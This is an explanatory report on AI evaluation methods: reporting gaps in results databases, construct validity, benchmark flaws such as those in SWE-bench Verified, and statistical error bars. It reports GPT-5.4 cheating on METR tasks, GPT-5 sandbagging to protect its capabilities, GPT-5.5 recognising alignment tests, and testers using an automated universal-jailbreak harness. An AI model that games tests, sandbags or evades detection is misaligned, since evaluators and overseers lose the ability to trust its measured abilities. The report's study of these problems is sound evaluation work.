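Reuel and colleagues used the site to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting from a minimal list. For ordinary tests, the list had only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length, and each was missing from more than 90% of results. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the required settings, and the developers' records contained none.

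Some of these gaps may come from how the results were collected, so the authors go too far in concluding that the gaps are a property of public reporting and would appear on any site that used the same sources. A developer may state the temperature in a footnote or appendix, where a program that copies a table of scores won't find it. Outsiders' results may look better because more of them arrive as harness logs, which store the settings automatically. The coalition's *Quickstart* describes every undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", but a blank field isn't evidence of intent. It means only that a reader of the database lacks the information, which is a problem whatever the cause.

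The site's current figure is lower. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of about 135,000 results are missing at least one item. This doesn't establish that reporting has improved, because both the collection and the check have changed. The original check looked for specific fields, whereas the new one counts an item as disclosed if any of several fields is present. For example, naming a value called "top_p" now counts as disclosing the decoding settings, even if the temperature is missing.

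The audit also found that the median benchmark had only three of 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. The database again accounts for some of the gap. Most benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that uses a language model to draft them from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, so the median benchmark probably had none. Its creators may have documented it well in a paper that the system had not processed.

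The third finding, which is harder to explain away, is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the roughly 50,000 pairings of model and benchmark. A reader could look for the kind of disagreement that exposed the MMLU problem in only about 900 pairings, and could compare a developer's result with an outsider's in only 180 of them. Second reports might exist outside the collection, but there would have to be very many of them to change this finding substantially.

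Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmarks' results and 0.8% of safety benchmarks' results. The safety figure is less encouraging than it looks because it covers only tests whose results reached the collection, not the private tests for dangerous capabilities that developers run before a release.

The site attributes 92% of its results to third parties, but in July 2026 the project's maintainers were still discussing what that label should mean. The website LLM Stats, for instance, collects other people's scores. If it republishes a developer's own figure, the evaluator is the developer, even though the source is independent. LLM Stats supplies only about 1% of the results in Every Eval Ever, so correcting its labels would change little. The same confusion could matter more for research papers, in which the people who built a model often report its scores.

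### Records of single answers

Most of these problems concern the description attached to a score, but records of individual answers let people examine the score itself. If two models each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, their scores can't show whether they fail on the same 20 requests or on different ones. A company that wants one model to check another's output needs to know this, because the check is useless when both models fail on the same request.

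Individual answers also show which questions are hard. Batzner and colleagues demonstrated this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))*

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to many models' answers yields estimates of every *θ* and *d*. The researchers applied it to three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game. The Wordle questions were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. The researchers concluded that GPQA may saturate quickly, while Wordle Arena should continue to provide questions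 that models fail. The formula assumes a single ability, so it would not show that a model had become expert in biology but remained poor at chemistry.

Every Eval Ever makes the file of individual answers optional, but a separate repository, OpenEval, is organized around those answers. OpenEval's paper, *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, explains that each entry contains one question and the answers of every model that has attempted it, along with the exact prompt each model received, the tools it had, and how the tester scored its answer. In one example, GPT-4o graded Gemini 3 Pro's answer against a checklist and gave it 0.78. Because the entry includes both the checklist and the answer, anyone who distrusts GPT-4o's grading can have a person or another model grade the answer again.

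OpenEval has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses, or about 36 responses per question. Its 64 benchmarks include several safety tests, such as SafetyBench and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse. Its provenance information is weaker than Every Eval Ever's because contributors don't have to give their name or affiliation.

Publishing every question and answer also risks contamination. The added risk is small for benchmarks that are already public. For a test that must stay secret to be useful, the tester would have to publish the average score and withhold the answers. Every Eval Ever allows this, but OpenEval's design does not.

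### What the databases don't hold

Both projects depend on voluntary contributions. To encourage them, Every Eval Ever now has a converter that can send results to the page where Hugging Face users choose a model, with a link back to the full record. The converter handles only four benchmarks so far, none of them a safety test. A model's owner can also hide results on that page, although the record remains in the Every Eval Ever database. A proposal at Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, would use the format as the basis for Drupal's own evaluation results, which is some sign of interest from outside the field.

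Safety tests make up a small part of the collection. The 25 benchmarks with the most results in Every Eval Ever mostly cover reasoning, knowledge and coding, and none is a dedicated safety test. Evaluation Cards now also lists AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, and 311 benchmarks from a safety and security suite called aiXamine. These additions will help answer questions about refusals and robustness. The EvalEval Coalition warns policymakers that a missing result is not evidence of safety and that the cards don't replace an audit.

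The format works best for tests in which one model answers questions in text. Batzner and colleagues say that it only partly supports images and sound, people's preferences between answers, and systems in which several agents interact. In July the maintainers planned to add workflows with more than one model, but only after making the format more modular. They had not resolved any of the 79 comments on the format.

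Studies of people using AI fit even less well. A record describes a model and its score, but in a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues, the scores belong to the participants, and the control group had no assigned model. The database already handles human results awkwardly, by listing "Human" as a model, which is among the 25 most frequently tested, with 545 runs. This approach works for comparing a model with a typical person on a quiz, but it leaves no obvious place to record how researchers recruited participants and assigned them to groups, or how many dropped out.

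Confidential results pose a different problem because everything in the database is public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine a test. A company could still use the format internally, giving an embedded evaluator the complete record and publishing a partial one. But Batzner and colleagues describe only how to mark a value as unknown or leave it out. If METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic were recorded under those rules, a reader could not tell whether METR knew a value but could not publish it, or nobody had measured it.

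## Checking that a test measures what it claims to

A complete record makes a test easier to repeat, but the score is still meaningless if the answer key contains mistakes or the model found the answers online. Testers also have to establish construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its users think it measures.

Two government guides explain how to check that a test measures what it claims to. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST listed no final version in its updates up to late November, so the draft still seems to be the current text. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July and is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing tests. The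 guides largely agree, but they are not independent, because the Network built on the NIST draft. NIST (2026) also noted in February that the Network's early consensus reflected much of the work of NIST's own centre.

### From a claim to a checked score

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help a novice fix a failed laboratory experiment, and plans to test this with a public benchmark of 200 written questions.

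**Defining the construct.** The staff first write down what they want to measure, what they will leave out, and which separate skills it involves. Rescuing a novice's experiment might take knowledge of biology, the ability to interpret a photograph of the result, and the judgment to ask what the novice did. Written questions mainly test the first, so the institute must either add other tests or narrow its claim. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, adds that a test should measure "only the phenomenon". If the questions demand a fussy answer format, for example, the score partly measures formatting.

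**Inspecting the items.** Someone who knows the subject then reads the questions and tries to answer them without the key. Reading only a few helps, but it can miss a lot. If 10 of the 200 questions are faulty, a reader who checks 20 at random has about a one in three chance of missing all 10.

**Test the scorer against human judgement.** A language model often grades the open answers. The International Network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample, and to ask beforehand whether they should automate the grading at all, because automation favours questions that a machine can mark easily. High agreement with people isn't enough. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it also passes. The measured score is

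*s · p + f · (1 − p)*

With *s* at 95% and *f* at 10%, a model that is right 5% of the time scores about 14%. The grader agrees with the humans on 90% of answers but still nearly triples the result. For a rare and dangerous ability, that error could change whether the model passes or fails a threshold. Testers who have measured *s* and *f* can reverse the formula to estimate the true score. Prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network mentions, makes a similar correction by combining a small set of human grades with a large set of automatic ones.

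**Elicitation experiments.** The staff now look for prompts and settings that bring out the ability. The Network advises dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for first attempts, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose the staff compare 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. If chance affected each result independently, the winning prompt would look about 13 percentage points better than it is. In practice the error would be smaller, because questions that happen to be easy raise every prompt's score.

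The split leaves only 40 to 60 of the 200 questions for the final score. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with a larger benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

Before the full run, staff do a small trial run and compare its scores with published ones, in case the hosting service is running a degraded copy of the model. They then read the transcripts and sort the model's failures by type. They use another language model to scan the transcripts they don't have time to read, after checking its labels against human ones. The Network recommends concentrating on failed runs and odd outputs, which is a sensible place to start. But cheating is found mostly among successful runs, so testers who investigate only failures will mainly find reasons to raise the score.

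**Documenting changes.** Each version of the test gets a number, such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes when the design changes significantly, and the last changes when someone fixes a bug. METR did something similar when it enlarged its suite of tasks and moved to the Inspect framework, announcing a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, and retesting models so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. In its glossary, the Network also describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. This would settle questions, such as how to count cheating, before anyone knows which answer gives the more welcome result.

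### What the guides leave out

The International Network's guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of agents. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the result. These exclusions include most of the evaluations that bear directly on safety, though the Network thinks many of its practices also suit agents. The Network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

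The NIST draft goes further, with a section on analysing and reporting results and some coverage of agents, but it too has limits. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well for tasks that are subjective, changing or involve people. On 24 November, NIST began to fill one gap with a separate draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

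In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs say that NIST's draft focuses too much on average accuracy. Accuracy treats all failures alike, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. The researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe failures are. They also want testers to reword instructions and simulate faults, because agents often handle a real software failure but fail when a request is rephrased.

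Neither guide is much help to a small organisation that lacks the resources for every step. The Network does not say which steps to drop. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises such testers to first work out which decision a result could change, then run a light test and follow it with a more thorough one only if it finds something.

### Seven ways a score can mislead

A tester who knows the direction of an error can at least say whether a score is more likely to be a lower or an upper bound on the true value.

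| Hazard | Usual cause | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | Wrong answer key, missing files, unstated requirements, careless scorer | Usually too low; too high if the scorer is lax | Have experts attempt the tasks; run an agent that does nothing |
| Contamination | Questions or answers in the training data or online | Too high | Write new questions; see whether the model can recite old ones |
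| Reward hacking | A shortcut in the task, scorer or sandbox | Too high | Read successful runs; close off the shortcut |
| Refusals | Safeguards or training stop the model from attempting a task | Too low in a capability test | Count refusals; use a version that does not refuse |
| Weak elicitation | Poor prompts, a bare harness or a small budget | Too low | Improve the setup and raise the budget until the score levels off |
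| Deliberate underperformance | A high score would conflict with a goal the model is pursuing | Too low | Add and remove the incentive, then compare |
| Evaluation awareness | Clues that the situation is a test | Uncertain; behaviour may look better than it is | Read the reasoning; compare versions with and without the clues |

The hazards can occur together and partly cancel, so a plausible score isn't evidence that none of them is present.

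Reward hacking can greatly change a headline figure. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower figure still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and is too high if they missed some cheating. It may be too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data behind its published estimates, so others can repeat the calculation.

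**Weak elicitation** produces the opposite error, a result that understates what the model can do. In the clearest measured case, the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI, which cites this figure, does not give the typical gain.

Weak elicitation also affects safeguard tests. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. They used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically at every turn. A tester who typed one forbidden request at a time would have learned much less about what a skilled attacker could do. Testing with an unlimited budget, however, may exaggerate the danger from attackers who have far less to spend.

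OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If attempts are independent, and each costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected cost is *c/q*. An attack that works 5% of the time at $80 an attempt costs an average of $1,600 per success. That is little money for a criminal group, so reporting only the 5% success rate would make the risk seem much lower than it is.

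**Refusals** are easy to confuse with inability. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. Its score is 42% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 60% if the tester leaves them out, but the 60% overstates the model's ability if the refused tasks were harder than the rest. Readers need the number of refusals to interpret either score. Searching transcripts for phrases like "I can't help with that" finds the obvious refusals but misses deliberately vague answers. The Network admits it has no robust method for preventing unintended refusals.

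**Contamination** can happen during training or during the test. Smith reported that NIST considers giving a model internet access a particularly consequential choice, because the model may look up the answers. The usual defence is to use unpublished questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme that tests models on such blind data. NIST warned against reading too much into early results, since the first version has few tasks. Blind questions are also hard to keep secret, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question during the first test, and only its promises and contracts prevent it from saving them.

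### When the model may know it is a test

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect than ordinary failure because the two can produce identical answers. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged in some evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Apollo later tested the model by leading it to believe that a high score might cause developers to remove one of its abilities or block its release. Its answers showed no sign of sandbagging. It answered every question correctly in two of the tests and scored 99.6% in a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

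Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the samples without it. In some, the model named the kind of test outright. It therefore seems to have recognised the test from the incentive itself, which Apollo could not remove without removing what it wanted to test. GPT-5.5's scores could mean that it is less inclined to sandbag than GPT-5 was, or that it recognised the test.

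The 52% also includes only suspicions that the model stated. The International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated awareness is still an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and to discuss how it could have affected the result.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't establish whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. This makes it hard to prove a model safe by testing, since neither a bad result nor a very good one would be reassuring. METR's concern is a stronger argument for monitoring how models behave in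 real work than for writing better test scenarios.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

One of the most widely used coding benchmarks still had many broken tasks after a large and careful review.

The original SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere published in 2023, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Those tests came from the human programmers' repair, so they sometimes rejected correct repairs that differed from it.

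In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded about two-thirds of the sample and released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original set, solved 33.2% of the new one, though the new set also had a larger share of easy problems.

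Companies quoted their scores on SWE-bench Verified for the next year and a half. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit and stopped using the benchmark. This time, engineers examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one case, they required a function with a specific name that the model had no way of knowing. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

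The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, and broken problems are bound to be common among those. But the 82 broken problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best models were already above 80%.

OpenAI also found contamination. For some tasks, all the leading models it tested, including its competitors' models, could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem description. A model that has memorised the original repair can supply the function name that the tests require, so it passes a problem that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers instead of more skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score,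 advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The case also shows why testers need to keep checking a benchmark as models improve, since a fault that hardly affected comparisons between weak models can determine how strong ones rank. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are broken and impossible to pass. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 45 sound ones and 10 broken ones, so 18% of its failures come from the broken tasks. For a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, the share is about 69%.

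### A checklist for agent benchmarks

The Network does not cover agents, so it refers readers to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Much of the checklist is for checking that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The rest covers reporting, including whether a benchmark's makers disclose the faults they know about.

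Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found errors that could overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The scorer for τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a language model as a judge, and the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

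The same customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, also marks some correct solutions as wrong. Princeton University researchers found errors in its answer key that made an agent look overconfident when it was rightly confident that it had solved a task. After they removed the tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents looked better at predicting their own success.

Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, reduced the test's overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Some of the checks cost almost nothing. For example, a tester can easily write an agent that does nothing and run it before paying to run a real model. If it earns any points, the test has a fault.

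### Who keeps a benchmark up to date

A valid test can become invalid when the world it describes changes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how they deal with this. One had noticed a wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of harmful content would not include. Another, who worked on mental health, said online communities kept inventing new ways to evade systems that detect harmful content.

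Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any published prompt would soon end up in training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. They lacked time, money and new data, and often didn't know whether anyone used their work. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used," said one, who had originally meant to maintain his.

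Five people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot represent the field. Their benchmarks covered topics such as bias, toxicity and well-being, so the interviews are little guide to tests for biological weapons or hacking. Still, the reason they gave for neglecting their tests is plausible, and it fits Arcadia Impact's trouble paying for the upkeep of Inspect Evals.

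The industry interviewees based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and complaints rather than published benchmarks, and they kept adapting their tests to what they found. As a result, the tests that are regularly updated with new evidence are mostly secret, while the public ones become outdated. Li and colleagues want companies to describe their internal methods and want benchmark developers to hear how their tests perform in practice. Companies could describe their methods without publishing any test questions.

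There is also no agreed way to retire a benchmark. Programmers who abandon a software package can mark it as deprecated, and anyone who installs it sees a warning. Benchmarks have no equivalent, so people keep citing them after the conditions that made them valid no longer hold. OpenAI is influential enough for its announcement about SWE-bench Verified to be noticed, but nobody else was required to follow it. The maintainers of a less famous safety test could publish a similar warning and reach almost none of its users.

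Li and colleagues call for shared rules on when to revise or withdraw a test. Their suggested triggers are saturation, a change in the meaning of the concept being measured, and a growing gap between the test's prompts and what people ask in practice. Evidence of contamination or a faulty scorer should also be a trigger. A useful retirement notice would give the last reliable version, the reason for retiring the test, and the conclusions that the old scores still support. For example, a contaminated benchmark may still be sound for models trained before it was published.

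### Who should review the tests

A benchmark's author knows what each question is for but is likely to miss ambiguities in it. Model developers have the money and motive to look for faults, but mostly those that lower their own models' scores. For example, OpenAI's second audit examined problems that its own model had failed. Nobody has the same commercial reason to examine problems that models pass too easily, though these may matter more in a safety test. If a test measures how reliably models refuse dangerous requests, a lax scorer makes every developer's models look safer than they are.

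Independent experts would have less stake in the result, but they may not agree. The mental-health researcher whom Li and colleagues interviewed needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading because even clinicians struggled to identify harm. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was informative, since people in different countries recognise different stereotypes. Disagreement over a factual question usually means the question is bad, but when the question is about harm, it may be better to publish the range of human grades than to argue until everyone agrees.

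Li and colleagues think standards bodies such as NIST could collect evidence on how benchmarks perform and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers. NIST already works with both companies and academics. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards as one of the centre's tasks, so a foreign developer whose model scores badly may not trust the centre to be impartial. The International Network includes ten members with different interests, so developers could find it more acceptable for this role, though it would need staff for the work.

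Human review alone probably can't keep pace. OpenAI's first review of SWE-bench had three developers look at each problem, making about 5,100 judgements in all, and dozens of faulty problems still passed. The maintainers of Inspect Evals already have Claude do much of the checking of new entries. Language models can read every transcript and try every task, which no team of volunteers would have time to do. But they may share the blind spots of the models under test, or accept the same wrong answer for the same reason.

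One workable approach is for language models to flag suspicious tasks and for people to examine both the flagged tasks and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is easy to cut when money is short, but it is the only way to estimate how many faulty tasks the models miss. If people find faults in 6 of 100 randomly sampled unflagged tasks, about 6% of all unflagged tasks are probably faulty, and a developer's two-point lead on that benchmark deserves little weight.

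## Chance, settings and disagreement between scores

A small lead on a benchmark can come from chance, even when every task is sound. The questions are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Testers can estimate the size of this sampling error. Two testers can also get different scores because they set up the test differently, and adding questions does not reduce that difference.

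### How far to trust 83 out of 100

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. These limits match the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If *p* is the score, *n* the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is

*[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)*

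Here *p* is 0.83 and *n* is 100, so *p + z²/2n* is 0.849 and the square root is 0.0388. Multiplying the root by 1.96 gives 0.076. Dividing both parts by 1.038 gives 0.818 ± 0.073, or about 74% to 89%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) argues that such ranges have become essential because people now use scores to decide whether a model meets a required standard. If the standard were 80%, this model would have passed, but its true ability could easily be below 80%.

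A simpler formula, *p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)*, gives nearly the same interval, 76% to 90%. But it fails when scores are close to 0 or 100%, as they often are in safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model is perfectly safe. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the simpler method for language-model benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that it works for thousands of questions but usually makes the error bars far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred.

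*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of such intervals, over many studies, that would contain the true value if all the assumptions held. ISED describes the interval slightly too generously, as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. The repeat would have its own sampling error, so its score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

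### Comparing two models

If a second model scores 87 on the same 100 questions, its interval runs from 79% to 92% and overlaps the first model's. The right way to compare the models is to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, not to check whether the intervals overlap. ISED relies on the overlap to say that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better, though its conclusion is correct for these two scores.

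If the tester knows only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

*√( 0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100 ) ≈ 0.050*

or 5.0 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point lead therefore runs from about −6 to +14.

A tester who has the individual answers can do better, because some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both. Suppose the answers are as follows.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
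|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 79 | 4 |
| **First model wrong** | 8 | 9 |

The 88 questions on which the models agree don't favour either of them. The lead comes from the other 12, and its standard error is

*√( 8 + 4 − (8 − 4)²/100 ) / 100 ≈ 0.034*

or 3.4 points. The interval shrinks to between −3 and +11, which still includes zero. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the second model is better.

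Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, contrary to a common rule. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article on household health surveys, explains that a lack of overlap implies a statistically significant difference, but that overlap doesn't rule one out. If both scores have a standard error *s*, their intervals stop overlapping once the gap exceeds 3.92*s*, but the gap is already significant at 2.77*s* (1.96 × √2 × *s*).

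With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would be 80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%. They overlap, but the 4-point difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero without pairing and 3.7 with pairing.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A test can also be too small to find a difference that exists. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions, which for one answer per question comes to

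*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / d²*

where *d* is the difference to detect and *v* is the variance that each question contributes to the comparison. For the two models above, *d* is 0.04. Without pairing, *v* is 0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.254, and each model needs about 1,250 questions. With pairing, *v* is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.118, and about 580 questions are enough.

A test with only 100 paired questions has about a 21% chance of detecting a real 4-point difference. A developer who reports "no significant difference" between a new model and its predecessor on such a test has therefore shown very little about whether the new model is more dangerous.

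Based on plausible but invented figures, Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Many specialised tests are much smaller. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198. In Miller's illustration for a test of that size, the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times.

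### Related questions and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a tester writes 20 harmful requests and words each in five ways. The model refuses all five versions of 16 requests and no version of the other four. It has refused 80 of 100 prompts, which gives an ordinary standard error of 4.0 points, but that is too low because the prompts cover only 20 different requests.

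Clustered standard errors correct for this. The tester adds up the deviations from the average score within each group, and then combines the groups:

*SE = (1/n) · √( Σ D(c)² )*

where *D(c)* is the total deviation in group *c*. Each refused request contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1, and each of the others contributes 5 × (−0.8) = −4. The sum of squares is 16 + 64 = 80, so the standard error is 8.9 points, more than twice the ordinary figure.

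Miller measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth, so testers have to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

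Repeated runs create the same problem. Ten answers to each of 100 questions make 1,000 answers but still only 100 questions. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. The variance of the final score is then

*(B + W/K) / n*

where *B* is the variance between questions, *W* is the average variance between answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. More answers reduce only the *W* part. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

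Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase *B*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that answers still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a hosting service groups requests into batches.

Whether *B* should count depends on the claim. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar ones. Enough repeats of the fixed questions can remove nearly all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because of the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark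 without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Most safety claims are about the wider population, since attackers don't restrict themselves to the published prompts.

NIST also applied generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models. Like item response theory, this method estimates a model's ability and the questions' difficulty together. It often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It also shows whether a model answers the same question inconsistently. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions much more consistently in one set than in the other.

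For safeguards, this difference can matter more than the average. A model that always refuses 83% of harmful requests and never refuses the rest scores the same as one that refuses every request 83% of the time. If an attacker tries each request ten times, the first model refuses 83% of them every time, while the second complies at least once with about 84% of them, assuming its answers are independent.

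### When the setup is the cause

Chance could account for at most one point of the gap between LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Even ten times as many questions would not have narrowed the gap.

To find out what causes such gaps, Batzner and colleagues reran three small models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They converted Stanford's official results and their own into the common record format, then matched questions by the text of the prompt and its correct answer. This let them compare scores question by question for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

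The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same numbering, but none of the examples matched. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and draws a random sample from it, using a fixed seed so that everyone should get the same sample. An update to pandas, a data-handling package, had changed the order of the rows, so the same seed picked different pairs. The researchers confirmed this by running the benchmark with the old and new versions of pandas. Anyone who had matched the results by example number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

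The largest disagreement among the matched results came from Pythia on a set of synthetic reasoning problems. The official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and earned a low but positive score. In the official run, the model began each answer with a line break. HELM treated a line break as the signal to stop, so it removed all the text before scoring, and the official zero therefore doesn't measure Pythia's ability to reason. The rerun probably did not have this problem because it used different software to serve the model.

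Chance seems to explain most of the disagreement on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, where about 92% of the scores matched for each model. The test deliberately samples varied answers. If a model has probability *q* of getting a question right on any run, two runs agree with probability

*q² + (1 − q)²*

which is 50% when *q* is one half and 92% when *q* is 4%. Some disagreement is therefore normal. But the setups weren't quite the same either, because the official files stored one answer per question where the rerun stored five.

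Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not determine their cause. The exercise used old, small models answering single questions, so it is a poor guide to how often such faults affect tests of current agents. It does show that a rerun can follow the published method and still test different questions, and that finding out why the scores differ requires individual answers and sometimes the original source code.

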